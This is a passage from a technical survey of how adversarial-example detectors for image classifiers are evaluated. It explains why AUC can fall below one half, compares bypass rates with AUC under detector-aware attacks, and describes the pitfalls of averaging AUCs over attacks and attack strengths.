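| JSMA | 0.8679 | 0.8572 | 0.8993 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.9127 | 0.9122 | 0.9332 |

The value for BIM-b passes all five checks, which leaves a reversed score as the explanation. The test had about 1,700 adversarial examples and 3,400 clean and noisy images, so the standard error is about 0.009, and the AUC is more than 50 standard errors below one half. One half is the right chance level because the metric is an ordinary AUC. A wrong sign in the program would have lowered the other four AUCs too. The overall AUC is the average of the AUCs against clean and noisy images, so neither can be higher than 0.053, which rules out the noisy images as the cause.

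Ma and colleagues' BIM-b attack always takes 50 steps, whereas BIM-a stops at the first wrong answer. They suggest that the extra steps push the image so far past the decision boundary that switching off half of the units hardly changes the prediction.

A calculation with two classes shows how this could happen. Suppose the predicted class's logit exceeds the other's by some margin, and dropout makes that margin vary by 30% in either direction.

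| Image | Average lead | Probability of the predicted class | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just past the boundary | 1 | 0.668 to 0.786 | 0.118 |
| Clean | 4 | 0.943 to 0.995 | 0.052 |
| Far past the boundary | 20 | 0.9999992 to almost 1 | less than 0.000001 |

The lead varies most in the last row, but the probability barely changes because it is already close to 1. FGSM takes a single step and leaves many images near the boundary, where uncertainty is high. A detector trained on these images learns to associate high uncertainty with attacks, so it ranks BIM-b examples, which have lower uncertainty than clean images, as more normal.

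Feinman and colleagues had observed the same effect on CIFAR-10 in 2017, when they compared the uncertainty of each adversarial example with that of its original. The adversarial version was more uncertain in 74.7% of cases for FGSM, 83.4% for BIM-a, 93.5% for JSMA and 92.9% for Carlini-Wagner, but only 4.0% for BIM-b.

The result depends on where the image ends up, and a larger change doesn't always take it farther past the boundary. In Feinman and colleagues' tests, BIM-b changed images by an average of 2.14 in the L2 norm, more than BIM-a (0.48) but less than FGSM (2.74), so the size of the change does not explain why the attacks' results differ.

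### Why reversing the sign does not solve the problem

Dropout uncertainty is highly informative about BIM-b. When Ma and colleagues trained the detector on BIM-b instead of FGSM, its AUC on BIM-b was 0.9732. This is almost exactly 1 − 0.0265 = 0.9735, where 0.0265 is the AUC on BIM-b after training on FGSM.

One would expect this near match, because a logistic regression with one input can only preserve or reverse the order of the scores. The training attack therefore affects AUC only by setting that direction. The other attacks fit this explanation. The AUC on BIM-a was 0.8160 after training on BIM-a and 0.8167 after training on FGSM, and on Carlini-Wagner it was 0.9139 and 0.9127. The random choice of units could explain these small differences.

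Kernel density is also a single number, but its AUC on BIM-b was 0.9870 after training on BIM-b and 0.8971 after training on FGSM. The training attack alone cannot explain this difference, so Ma and colleagues' two experiments must have differed in something else, possibly the way they rescaled the test data.

Reversing the sign of the FGSM-trained detector's score would fix its result on BIM-b but ruin the other four, as the third column below shows. An attacker could then avoid detection by stopping at the first misclassification, which turns BIM-b into BIM-a.

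| Test attack | AUC as trained | AUC with the sign reversed | Calculated AUC of a two-sided score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.7053 | 0.2947 | 0.58 |
| BIM-a | 0.8167 | 0.1833 | 0.70 |
| BIM-b | 0.0265 | 0.9735 | 0.95 |
| JSMA | 0.8679 | 0.1321 | 0.77 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.9127 | 0.0873 | 0.84 |

The last column is for a two-sided score, which treats both unusually high and unusually low uncertainty as suspicious. Suppose clean and adversarial scores are normally distributed with equal spread, and the two-sided score is the distance from the clean mean. If a is an adversarial score and c a clean one, both measured from that mean, the adversarial example is farther away exactly when a − c and a + c have the same sign. With equal spreads these two quantities are independent, and each is positive with probability p, the ordinary AUC. So

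two-sided AUC = p² + (1 − p)²

Under these assumptions the two-sided AUC cannot fall below one half, but it is lower than the AUC in the better direction, by 7 to 12 points on each of the four attacks that the original detector ranked correctly. Real uncertainty scores can't be negative and are close to zero for many clean images, so they are not normally distributed, and the actual AUCs could be quite different.

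A two-sided score also has trouble detecting adversarial images whose uncertainty is near normal. BIM images have high uncertainty when they first fool the classifier and low uncertainty by the end of the attack, so at some number of steps in between, their uncertainty is probably ordinary on average. An evaluator should test several stopping points between BIM-a and BIM-b to find where this happens.

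A two-sided score may have worked for Kim and colleagues. They smoothed each image with a median filter and recorded how the output of a deepfake classifier called EFFORT changed. When they used the signed change as the score, the AUC was about 0.09 for comparing unaltered fake faces with images from attacks aimed at two other classifiers. They later used the size of the change, regardless of direction, and the AUC was 0.81 on a broader set of AI-generated images. But they also switched to unrounded logits and used more attacks, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from ignoring direction.

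### Combining several scores

Density and uncertainty complement each other on BIM-b. In Feinman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, 98.8% of BIM-b examples had a lower density than their originals, as did between 70% and 92% of the examples from each of the other four attacks. Low density was therefore a sign of attack for all five methods, but whether uncertainty rose or fell depended on the method.

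Feinman and colleagues trained their combined detector on examples of all their attacks. Its AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.954 against BIM-b and between 0.722 and 0.922 against the others, so it could detect BIM-b without falling below one half on the other attacks. *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reports a similar pattern. When the classifier was highly confident, a measure of closeness to the predicted class worked better than uncertainty, and combining all the measures worked best.

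These results do not show that the combination would work on an unseen attack. A detector trained only on FGSM may give high uncertainty a positive weight, which would make it less likely to flag BIM-b. Ma and colleagues did not report testing the combined scores this way.

Zhou and Wang show that combining two scores can fail to help when one of them is reversed on some images. They standardised their noise-based score and a score based on reconstruction error, then averaged the two. The average had an AUC of 0.829, slightly below the 0.835 of the reconstruction score alone, even though the two scores did best on different generators. Zhou and Wang attribute the lack of improvement to the noise-based score being reversed on images from Stable Diffusion and a related generator.

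A detector that combines several scores can also work well in a small trial and fail later. Kim and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis distance at five layers of a network. Against compressed real faces, the AUC was 0.193 at one layer and 0.463 at another, but a logistic regression on all five distances reached 1.000 with 100 images of each kind.

After the class averages and spreads were recalculated on a full test set of 24,404 images, the detector caught none of the 1,002 adversarial images. The average distance had become 6.75 times as large, so the learned boundary no longer applied. None of five attempted repairs caught more than 4.4% of the adversarial images. One of them, reversing the distances, couldn't help because it changed the sign of the scores and the problem was their scale.

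*Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith, 2018) proposes improving the uncertainty estimate by using an ensemble of probabilistic models. This addresses weaknesses in dropout, but an attack that made all the models confidently wrong could still produce low uncertainty.

### Two low results that remain unexplained

Ma and colleagues also report AUCs below one half for detectors tested on the same attack they were trained on. On MNIST, dropout uncertainty had an AUC of 0.3237 against FGSM and 0.2546 against BIM-b. Each test had nearly 2,000 adversarial examples, so chance can't explain these results, and neither can an unseen attack. If the logistic regression had ranked the examples in the opposite order, the AUCs would have been 0.68 and 0.75.

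One possible cause is that logistic regression does not optimise AUC. With a single input feature, the sign of its weight depends on which group has the higher mean. If a few adversarial examples had very high uncertainty and the rest had low uncertainty, the adversarial mean could be higher even though the clean example was more uncertain in most adversarial–clean pairs. The regression would then give higher adversarial scores to more uncertain examples, and AUC would fall below one half.

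The noisy images might also contribute. In Feinman and colleagues' MNIST tests, 60.7% of BIM-b examples were more uncertain than their clean originals, but only 35.6% were more uncertain than noisy versions of the same images. Higher uncertainty therefore tends to distinguish BIM-b examples from clean images, while lower uncertainty tends to distinguish them from noisy ones. But this doesn't explain the FGSM result, because 92.2% of FGSM examples were more uncertain than their originals and 79.5% were more uncertain than the noisy versions. Feinman and colleagues used a different network, so their percentages may not apply to Ma and colleagues' classifier.

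Ma and colleagues comment only that the uncertainty measure failed to detect most of these attacks. The AUC on the training data, and separate AUCs for clean and noisy images, would help find the cause. Combining uncertainty with kernel density raised the two AUCs to 0.8243 and 0.9881, but density alone reached 0.7812 and 0.9861, so uncertainty contributed little to the second result.

### Reversals in confidence scores

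Any score that treats a confident prediction as normal can be reversed in the same way. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested 16 detectors that use an existing classifier, without retraining it, to find inputs unlike its training data. On ImageNet-1K, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, 12 of the 16 had an AUC below 0.06 against PGD. The same 12 had AUCs between 0.60 and 0.74 against FGSM, so the low AUCs against PGD were not simply the result of scores with the wrong sign. The table shows four of the 16.

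| Anomaly score | PGD | FGSM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low classifier confidence | 0.041 | 0.705 | 0.608 |
| Low value of the largest logit | 0.001 | 0.742 | 0.634 |
| Distance to nearest training images | 0.557 | 0.684 | 0.581 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.9995 | 0.529 | 0.492 |

PGD fooled the classifier on 99.97% of images, so an unusual selection of fragile images cannot explain the near-zero AUCs. The likely cause is that PGD's extra steps raise the classifier's confidence and its largest logit, which FGSM and DeepFool raise less. Ma and colleagues give the same explanation for BIM-b.

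Lorenz and colleagues call the performance of all 16 detectors inadequate, which is fair if the detectors are used as designed. But an AUC of 0.001 means that the largest logit separates PGD examples from clean images almost perfectly. The Mahalanobis distance has the opposite strengths, with an AUC that is near-perfect on PGD but close to one half on FGSM and DeepFool. Its success may also depend on image quality, since compression reversed a similar score in Kim and colleagues' tests.

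The reversal was stronger on datasets with more classes. Against PGD, classifier confidence had an AUC of 0.436 on CIFAR-10, 0.270 on CIFAR-100 and 0.041 on ImageNet-1K. This may be because a CIFAR-10 classifier already has almost full confidence on most clean images, so an attack has little room to raise it. The networks and budgets also differed, so the number of classes may not be the only cause.

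Strong attacks don't reverse every detector score. Confidence worked well against PGD in Vashagh and Razavi-Far's CIFAR-10 test with a CLIP-style classifier. Lyons Keenan and colleagues' detector caught multi-step attacks more easily, with reported AUCs of 0.982 on PGD and 0.972 on AutoAttack, compared with 0.880 on single-step FGSM.

### High-confidence examples and dimensionality

Pushing an image past the boundary can also weaken a detector without bringing its AUC below one half. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, tested Ma and colleagues' LID detector on Carlini-Wagner attacks with different values of κ, the required confidence. They attacked 1,000 correctly classified images from each dataset, then trained a separate detector for each value of κ and another on all five values together. The table shows their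 results on CIFAR-10.

| κ | AUC, trained at the same κ | Attacks detected, trained at the same κ | AUC, trained on all five values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.991 | 89% | 0.842 |
| 10 | 0.939 | 65% | 0.832 |
| 20 | 0.832 | 43% | 0.822 |
| 30 | 0.829 | 43% | 0.820 |
| 40 | 0.829 | 40% | 0.821 |

The detector's advantage largely disappears by κ = 20, even though it was trained on the exact attack it faces. Training on all five values lowers the AUC at low confidence without improving it at high confidence. The lowest AUC Lu and colleagues report is 0.735, on MNIST, so none falls below one half. Training on the right attack may have prevented a reversal, since a detector that has seen high-confidence examples can learn which direction to use. Lu and colleagues do not report AUCs for a detector trained only at κ = 0 and tested at κ = 40, the closest equivalent to the BIM-b test.

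High confidence alone is not enough to defeat LID. BIM-b also produces confident mistakes, and LID had an AUC of 0.9161 on that attack even after training only on FGSM. This result counts against one possible explanation for the decline, that a high-confidence image lies entirely among the training images of the wrong class. Its neighbours would then come from one region of the data again, and its LID would fall towards that of a clean image.

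Lu and colleagues also made adversarial examples on one network and tested them on another. On CIFAR-10, the LID detector caught only 1% of the Carlini-Wagner examples at κ = 0 and 18% at κ = 40, so higher-confidence attacks were easier to catch in this test. The 1% rate could mean that the score was reversed, or only that the threshold was too high. They report neither an AUC nor a false-positive rate for this test, so we can't tell which.

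### Attacks that aim for the boundary

A detector trained on confident mistakes can have the opposite problem, because some attacks are designed to produce images that leave the classifier as uncertain as possible. Granese and colleagues illustrate this with a toy example of two overlapping clusters of points on a plane. Cross-entropy attacks moved points into the other cluster, while Gini attacks gathered them along the boundary between the clusters.

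Granese and colleagues then trained a support vector machine, a classifier that can learn curved boundaries, to separate attacked points from clean ones. Training on cross-entropy attacks gave 71% accuracy on those attacks but 62% on Gini attacks. Training on Gini attacks gave 87% accuracy on those attacks but 63% on cross-entropy attacks.

These are accuracies at one threshold, so they don't show whether the ranking reversed. This detector learns which areas of the plane contain attacked points, so it may miss attacks that land elsewhere. A detector that used only distance from the decision boundary would be more likely to reverse the ranking. If it learned from Gini attacks that points near the boundary are suspicious, it would rank points deep inside the wrong cluster as normal.

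Training the detector on both objectives gave an accuracy of 79.8% on Gini attacks and 66.3% on cross-entropy attacks. Accuracy on Gini attacks was about 18 points higher than with training on cross-entropy alone, but accuracy on cross-entropy attacks was only about 3 points higher than with training on Gini alone. Many of the cross-entropy points land among clean points of the other cluster, where a detector that uses only their position has little to distinguish them by.

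## What happens to AUC when the attack takes the detector into account

The reversals in the previous section were a side effect of pushing images deep into the wrong class, which happened to lower their anomaly scores. A detector-aware attacker lowers the score on purpose by searching for an image that the classifier mislabels and the detector scores as normal.

Clean images are not optimized to lower the detector's score, so their scores vary naturally, and some are high because the photograph is noisy or unusual. An attack whose objective keeps favoring lower scores can push adversarial examples below the typical clean value. When nearly every adversarial example scores lower than nearly every clean image, the AUC approaches 0.

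The two-sided score from the previous section would catch such an attack, but an attacker who knows the detector uses this score can aim for the score of a typical clean input instead.

### AUC depends on where the attack stops

An adversarial example only has to score below the threshold to get past a detector. Suppose clean scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of clean images. The table compares four possible outcomes of an attack.

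| Adversarial scores | AUC | Share that pass the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Mean −2, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.04 | over 99.9% |
| Same distribution as clean scores | 0.50 | 95% |
| Mean 1, standard deviation 0.3 | 0.83 | 98% |
| All just below 1.645 | 0.95 | 100% |

The two-normal formula gives AUCs of Φ(−2/√1.25) = 0.04 for the first row and Φ(1/√1.09) = 0.83 for the third. In the third row, the threshold is 2.15 standard deviations above the adversarial mean, so 98% of the adversarial examples fall below it.

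By AUC, the detector fails completely in the first row and does fairly well in the third, but an operator would see no difference because almost every attack gets through in both. In the extreme case, shown in the last row, an attack can evade a threshold set at 5% FPR every time and still leave an AUC of 0.95, because an example just below the threshold scores higher than 95% of clean images. With the threshold at 1% FPR, the AUC could be 0.99.

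AUC therefore depends partly on how far the attacker chose to push the attack, so evaluators should also report the bypass rate, the share of successful adversarial examples that the detector accepts at its actual threshold. For comparison, flagging 5% of all images at random would give a bypass rate of 95%.

### A verifier trained on attacks against itself

The verifier in *Learning to Verify* is a recent attempt to build a detector that survives this kind of attack. An earlier section used its SVHN result, an AUC above one half with almost no detection at 5% FPR. Vashagh and Razavi-Far build it as follows:

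1. Train an ordinary classifier on 70% of the training images, then freeze it.
2. Make a copy of the classifier. This copy is the verifier, and only the verifier learns from here on.
3. Alter training images, within an L-infinity budget of 8/255, so that they mislead the classifier and also challenge the verifier as it currently stands.
4. Train the verifier to give the correct labels for the altered images, while keeping its answers on clean images close to the classifier's.

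If the classifier labels an altered image of a panda "gibbon", the verifier should still classify it as a panda. The verifier then gives "gibbon" a low probability, so the anomaly score is high.

The altered images in step 3 must also produce activations inside the classifier that resemble those of genuine members of the wrong class. For each class, Vashagh and Razavi-Far select up to 256 internal activations that best distinguish genuine members from images attacked to look like members. They call this pattern an activation signature and use it only during training.

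They tested the verifier on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10 (a set of larger photographs in ten classes), with three seeds for each dataset. Every test used 1,000 successful adversarial examples, made only from images that the classifier had labelled correctly. The attacks produced the target class in 96.4% to almost 100% of attempts, and none exceeded its budget.

Four other detectors served as baselines: classifier confidence, energy (a score computed from all the logits), a simplified Mahalanobis distance, and a logistic regression on internal activations. Each was tested with an attack optimised against its own score. The table shows averages over three seeds for PGD with a budget of 8/255.

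| Detector | CIFAR-10: AUC | CIFAR-10: bypass | SVHN: AUC | SVHN: bypass | STL-10: AUC | STL-10: bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 0.791 | 57.2% | 0.808 | 56.9% | 0.799 | 51.3% |
| Activation regression | 0.030 | 98.0% | 0.083 | 98.6% | 0.370 | 100.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.006 | 100.0% | 0.162 | 97.0% | 0.118 | 99.7% |
| Energy | 0.019 | 99.3% | 0.070 | 97.0% | 0.012 | 99.9% |
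| Confidence | 0.027 | 99.4% | 0.091 | 97.2% | 0.016 | 99.9% |

All twelve baseline AUCs are below one half, and all twelve bypass rates are higher than random flagging would give. Both columns are needed because a higher AUC does not always mean a lower bypass rate. The activation regression has an AUC twelve times as high on STL-10 as on CIFAR-10, but it misses every attack on STL-10 and catches 2% on CIFAR-10.

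The verifier does far better, but more than half of the attacks still get through. Part of the reason may be its accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10 it was right on 85.7% of the clean test images, compared with 93.4% for the classifier, so it must have contradicted a correct answer on at least 7.7% of them. Each of those images scores above 0.5. A single threshold that flagged only 5% of clean images would therefore have to be above 0.5 too, and an attack could pass it even when the verifier still preferred another answer. (The actual detector uses a separate threshold for each predicted class, but the same pressure applies.)

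The comparison in the table is somewhat uneven because the verifier was trained on detector-aware attacks, while confidence, energy and Mahalanobis distance involve no such training. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the effect of this training in an ablation that removed one component at a time. On CIFAR-10, leaving out the adaptive training cut the AUC against PGD from 81.66% to 0.98% and raised the bypass rate from 53.8% to 99.8%. Without it, a second network is no harder to fool than a confidence score. The ablation may come from a single run, since they don't state how many seeds it used and its starting AUC differs from the three-seed average of 79.1%, but the drop is much too large for that to change the conclusion.

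The signatures, by contrast, did not help detection, though they did improve clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a verifier trained without them had a higher AUC (0.832) and a lower bypass rate (51.1%). On SVHN, the AUC was also higher without signatures (0.855 compared with 0.805), but this comparison seems to use two seeds instead of the stated three, because each run's bypass rate is a multiple of 0.1% and no three such rates can average the reported 56.35%.

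Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested two attacks that the verifier had not trained on, a variant of PGD and a version of AutoAttack refined against the detector. On CIFAR-10, the AUCs for these two attacks and the one used in training were all between 0.790 and 0.792. This is limited evidence that the verifier generalizes to new attacks, because all three used the same norm and budget, and the refinement of AutoAttack also used PGD.

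A Carlini-Wagner-style attack with an L2 budget of 3.0 was a harder test. On CIFAR-10, the AUC was 0.645 and the bypass rate was 95.6%, which is slightly worse than random flagging and similar to the third row of the invented example. The verifier did much better on STL-10, with an AUC of 0.879 and a bypass rate of 37.6%. Image size may explain the difference. The L-infinity budget of 8/255 used in training allows an L2 change of at most 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image, so this attack could make much larger changes than any seen in training. On STL-10's 96 × 96 images, the same training budget allows an L2 change of up to 5.2, which is more than the attack's 3.0.

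### Detectors that measure distance or reconstruction error

Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDetect*, apply familiar geometric scores to vision-language models, including LID and the average distance from an image's internal representation to its ten nearest neighbours in a batch of clean images. In their detector-aware tests, the attacker knows which score the defender uses but has to estimate it with a different batch of clean images. The table gives some of the resulting AUCs on Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs.

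| Model and attack | Score | Detector-unaware | Detector-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (convolutional), image attack | Neighbour distance | 0.9999 | 0.678 |
| ALBEF, image attack | Neighbour distance | 0.998 | 0.514 |
| CLIP (transformer), image attack | LID | 0.994 | 0.316 |
| ALBEF, attack on the joint image-text representation | LID | 0.743 | 0.898 |

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues conclude that the method remains robust. That conclusion is hard to accept for neighbour distance, whose AUCs under detector-aware attack were all between 0.498 and 0.745 across four models and two datasets. LID did better in most cases but fell well below 0.5 in the third row.

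The last row is odd because an attacker who knows the detector could always submit the detector-unaware image, so they should never do worse than one who doesn't. AUC rose under the detector-aware attack in 8 of the 40 comparisons, which suggests that the attack was poorly optimised there. Another possible cause is the batch size, which the researchers halved between the two tests for ALBEF and a similar model, TCL. All eight comparisons involved one of these models. Either way, the eight results are not evidence of robustness.

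*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) examines a different task, distinguishing AI-generated images from photographs. The three detectors it studies pass an image through a generator's autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. Generated images tend to be rebuilt more accurately than photographs, so a low reconstruction error suggests that an image is generated. The attacker alters a generated image to raise this error.

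AUC generally fell to 0.5 or less at L-infinity budgets of 3/255 or 4/255. The tests used 100 photographs and 300 images from three generators. With 100 photographs and 100 generated images in each comparison, the standard error is about 0.04, so an AUC near 0.5 isn't enough to tell whether a score was uninformative or slightly reversed.

One of the two attacks directly increases the reconstruction error, which the simplest detector, AEROBLADE, uses as its score. The other moves the image's compressed representation away from the original one, which raises the error indirectly. The remaining two detectors adjust the error, for example by subtracting the error for a blurred copy. Demchenko and colleagues tested all three detectors on the same altered images, and the AUC fell for each. Changing how a detector calculates its score from reconstruction error may therefore offer little protection.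 One of the detectors also has an optional second part, which the attack does not target and which checks how well the generator's denoising step handles the image. In a test on 100 images, this part separated altered images from photographs better as the attack grew stronger.

### The weight on the detector's score

The weight λ, introduced earlier as a stealth setting, sets how much a low anomaly score counts in the attack's objective. Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida (2024), in *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks*, found that increasing λ makes the attack harder to detect only up to a point.

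The detector combines the outputs of four small networks that read the classifier's logits. Each network was trained on PGD examples made with a different objective. The table gives the AUCs on CIFAR-10 when PGD targeted the classifier and all four networks together.

| L2 budget | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 1 | Weight 5 | Weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.639 | 0.624 | 0.650 | 0.669 | 0.672 |
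| 0.5 | 0.794 | 0.468 | 0.546 | 0.645 | 0.668 |
| 1 | 0.914 | 0.472 | 0.578 | 0.699 | 0.731 |

At a budget of 1, raising the attack's weight on evading the detector from 0 to 0.1 halves the AUC and raises the FPR at 95% TPR from 26% to 98%. The detector does better at larger weights, possibly because the attack then fools the classifier less often. These AUCs use worst-case scoring, which counts an image as detected only if the detector flags every successful attack on it, so the detector has fewer chances to miss one when fewer attacks succeed. Comparing success rates at each weight would test this explanation. Worst-case scoring can also put the chance level below one half, so an AUC of 0.47 here does not prove that the detector's ranking is reversed.

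The weight also changes how the budget affects AUC. With a weight of 0, AUC rises with the budget, as it did for most detectors in the section on attack strength. With a weight of 0.1, AUC falls from 0.624 to 0.468 and then levels off, because the attacker can use the larger budget to evade the detector.

An evaluator who tried only a weight of 10 would report an AUC of 0.731 at the largest of these budgets and miss the 0.472. The most damaging weight isn't always 0.1. When Granese and colleagues attacked the four networks one at a time with an L-infinity budget of 0.5, the AUC was 0.621 at a weight of 0.1 and 0.549 at a weight of 1. Evaluators should try several weights at every budget and report the lowest AUC.

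### A strong detector or a weak attack

A high AUC under a detector-aware attack can mean that the detector is good or that the attack is weak, and past results give reason to suspect a weak attack. In 2021, Bryniarski and colleagues reduced the detection rate of four published detectors to zero.

Two signs in the results can suggest that an attack was weaker than it could have been. As with GeoDetect, a detector-aware attack should not be easier to detect than a detector-unaware one. A larger budget should not help the detector either, because the attacker can still use every image the smaller budget allowed. In the table above, AUC at a weight of 10 rises from 0.672 to 0.731 as the budget grows, so that attack was probably much weaker than the best possible one. Neither sign is conclusive, because the set of images on which the attack succeeds can also change.

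*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes a more direct check, which gives the attack a problem that certainly has a solution. For each clean image, the evaluator draws random altered versions, some well inside the perturbation budget and some at its edge, then keeps the classifier's inner layers but replaces the last one with a new layer that separates the two sets perfectly. Every version at the edge is then an adversarial example for the modified classifier. If the attack can't find one, it is too weak to support any claim about the original defence.

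A detector requires two versions of the test. In the regular version, the planted examples are ones the detector accepts, so the attack has to fool the classifier without being flagged. But the detector may rarely flag anything in this artificial problem, and then an attack that ignores it would pass. In the inverted version, the attack therefore has to find an example that the detector does flag, so only an attack that responds to the detector should pass both.

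Zimmermann and colleagues required a success rate of at least 95% and applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences. Eleven evaluations failed, including all three that involved detectors. Yang and colleagues reported 99% robust accuracy for one of those three defences, but their attack targeted only the classifier. That attack found 26% of the planted examples in the regular test and 63% in the inverted one. A new attack that also targeted the detector scored 99% and cut robust accuracy to below 12%.

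Passing the test doesn't prove that an attack is strong. Two flawed evaluations passed, one because the mistake was in how the researchers used the attack. They had started from the classifier's predicted label instead of the true one, so the attack sometimes corrected an error. An attack that fails the test can still be useful, since four of the improved attacks that broke these defences also fell short of 95%. Zimmermann and colleagues also recommend comparing the attack with random guessing, because passing a test that random changes can pass is little evidence of a strong attack.

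The same kind of attack that was used on the verifier defeated all four baselines, so it wasn't weak in general. But Vashagh and Razavi-Far report no planted-example test, and an attack that works on a confidence score may still be less effective against a network trained to resist it. The verifier's 57% bypass rate on CIFAR-10 is therefore best read as a minimum for what an attacker could achieve.

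### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt very good results. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) as Hard as Classifying Them*, Florian Tramèr (2022) proved that anyone with a robust detector could in principle build a classifier that is robust to attacks half as large.

A classifier and its detector are together robust up to a distance ε from a clean image if they accept the clean image and label it correctly, and reject or correctly label each image within ε of it. We can then classify a possibly attacked image x by searching all the images within ε/2 of x for one that the detector accepts, and using the classifier's label for that image.

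If an attacker made x by moving a clean image by at most ε/2, the search must find an image, because the clean image is in range. The image found is at most ε/2 from x, and so at most ε from the clean image. The detector accepted the image found, so its label must be correct. The new classifier is therefore robust up to ε/2 and makes no more errors than the detector and classifier it came from.

However, the proof does not provide a classifier that anyone could run, because there are far too many images within ε/2 of x to check them all. An efficient robust detector might therefore exist even where no efficient robust classifier does, and the theorem doesn't rule out robust detectors in general.

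It gives readers a way to judge how ambitious a claim is. A detector with 5% false alarms that missed only 1% of the strongest possible attacks at 8/255 would imply a classifier, however slow, that was right on about 94% of images under attack at 4/255. If such a classifier would be a major advance, the detector's result is more likely due to a weak attack. The verifier's results don't imply such an advance, since more than half of the attacks get past it.

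### Testing a batch instead of a single image

Tramèr's argument concerns decisions about single images. A detector that examines many images together has more evidence, and Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *USAD* that the extra evidence can make up for what a detector-aware attack hides in each image.

Their method compares a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones. It computes two statistics from the classifier's internal features. One measures how widely the features spread across the batch, and the other measures how much each image's features vary when a little random noise is added. To set the threshold, it repeatedly shuffles the incoming and reference images together and recomputes the statistic. It flags a batch if the real value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, which limits false alarms to 5% of clean batches.

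The table therefore gives power, the share of adversarial batches flagged, instead of AUC. The attacks are on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255, and chance level is about 0.05.

| Statistic | Detector-unaware PGD, 10 images | Detector-aware, 10 images | Detector-aware, 20 images | Detector-aware, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature spread | 1.000 | 0.186 | 0.326 | 0.614 |
| Response to noise | 0.486 | 0.388 | 0.714 | 0.914 |
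| Both combined (USAD) | 1.000 | 0.818 | 0.998 | 1.000 |

Feature spread detects the detector-unaware attack perfectly but is nearly useless against the detector-aware one with ten images. The combination keeps a power of 0.818, and doubling the batch makes detection almost perfect. However, Zhou and colleagues optimised a separate attack against each row's statistic, so the table doesn't show how well the combination would detect images made to defeat one of its parts.

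Every image in these batches was adversarial, but a real attacker could mix adversarial images with ordinary traffic. Zhou and colleagues tested such mixing for the detector-unaware attack, using batches of 50. USAD flagged 90% of batches with 20 adversarial images but only 35% of those with 10. Feature spread alone flagged 78% of the batches with 10, so combining the statistics made detection worse in that case. A detector-aware attacker who also diluted the batch would presumably be even harder to catch.

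In the earlier example of 100 attacks among a million images, most batches of ten would contain no adversarial image, and nearly all the others would contain only one. If 5% of clean batches triggered false alarms, the operator would have to investigate about 5,000 clean batches out of 100,000 total. A correct alarm wouldn't identify which images were altered, and a harmless change in the incoming photographs could also trigger an alarm. Batch testing is better suited to an attacker who has to send many altered images close together.

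## What is lost when AUC is averaged over attacks and strengths

A full evaluation produces dozens of AUCs, one for each combination of dataset, attack and strength. Papers often average them because a single number is easy to compare and to quote in an abstract. But the average depends on how much weight each attack gets, and an attacker can choose which attack to use.

### The mix of attacks behind an average

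Ma and colleagues trained a detector based on dropout uncertainty on FGSM examples. Its AUC was between 0.705 and 0.913 on four attacks but only 0.027 on BIM-b, which pushes images deep into the wrong class. A reader who saw only the mean of the five, 0.666, would expect a mediocre detector and would not know that it ranks 97% of pairs in the wrong order on BIM-b.

A mean that counts every attack equally is a macro-average. It is the probability of a correctly ranked pair when someone picks the attack at random, with equal chances. Other mixes of attacks need other weights:

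average AUC = w₁ · AUC₁ + w₂ · AUC₂ + …

where the weights add up to 1. An attacker who discovered the weakness would use BIM-b every time, which gives it a weight of 1 and reduces the average to 0.027. No set of weights can produce an average below the lowest AUC, so the minimum is the safer figure when the attacker can choose.

The table summarises all three of the FGSM-trained detectors.

| Detector | Mean AUC | Lowest AUC | Mean without BIM-b |
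|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout uncertainty | 0.666 | 0.027 (BIM-b) | 0.826 |
| Kernel density | 0.801 | 0.649 (FGSM) | 0.778 |
| LID | 0.879 | 0.823 (BIM-a) | 0.870 |

LID has the highest AUC on each of the five attacks, so it would have the highest average under any weights. The per-attack AUCs are enough to rank it first without averaging, at least for these attacks and this dataset.

The means are much less informative about the other two detectors. Dropout uncertainty does better than kernel density on four of the five attacks, although its lead on Carlini-Wagner is negligible. Kernel density's mean is almost 14 points higher entirely because of BIM-b. If the other four attacks are equally common, kernel density has the higher average only when BIM-b makes up more than about 5% of attacks, and nobody knows what that share would be in deployment.

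The mean of many AUCs is less noisy than any single AUC, so a developer can use a macro-average to track small improvements on a fixed set of tests. But the macro-average doesn't measure how well the detector would perform against an attacker who looks for its weakest point.

### Averages over attack strengths

An average over strengths depends on which strengths the evaluator tested. In Granese and colleagues' results for kernel density with dropout uncertainty, the AUC against cross-entropy PGD ranged from 0.542 to 0.998 over seven L2 budgets, with a mean of 0.755. The mean is 0.588 over the four budgets up to 0.5 and 0.977 over the three from 1 upwards.

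Adding three even larger budgets, each with an AUC close to 1, would raise the overall mean to about 0.83 even if the detector stayed the same. An attacker would have no reason to use those budgets when a much smaller one fools the classifier on most images and is far harder to detect.

### Pooling the examples from several attacks

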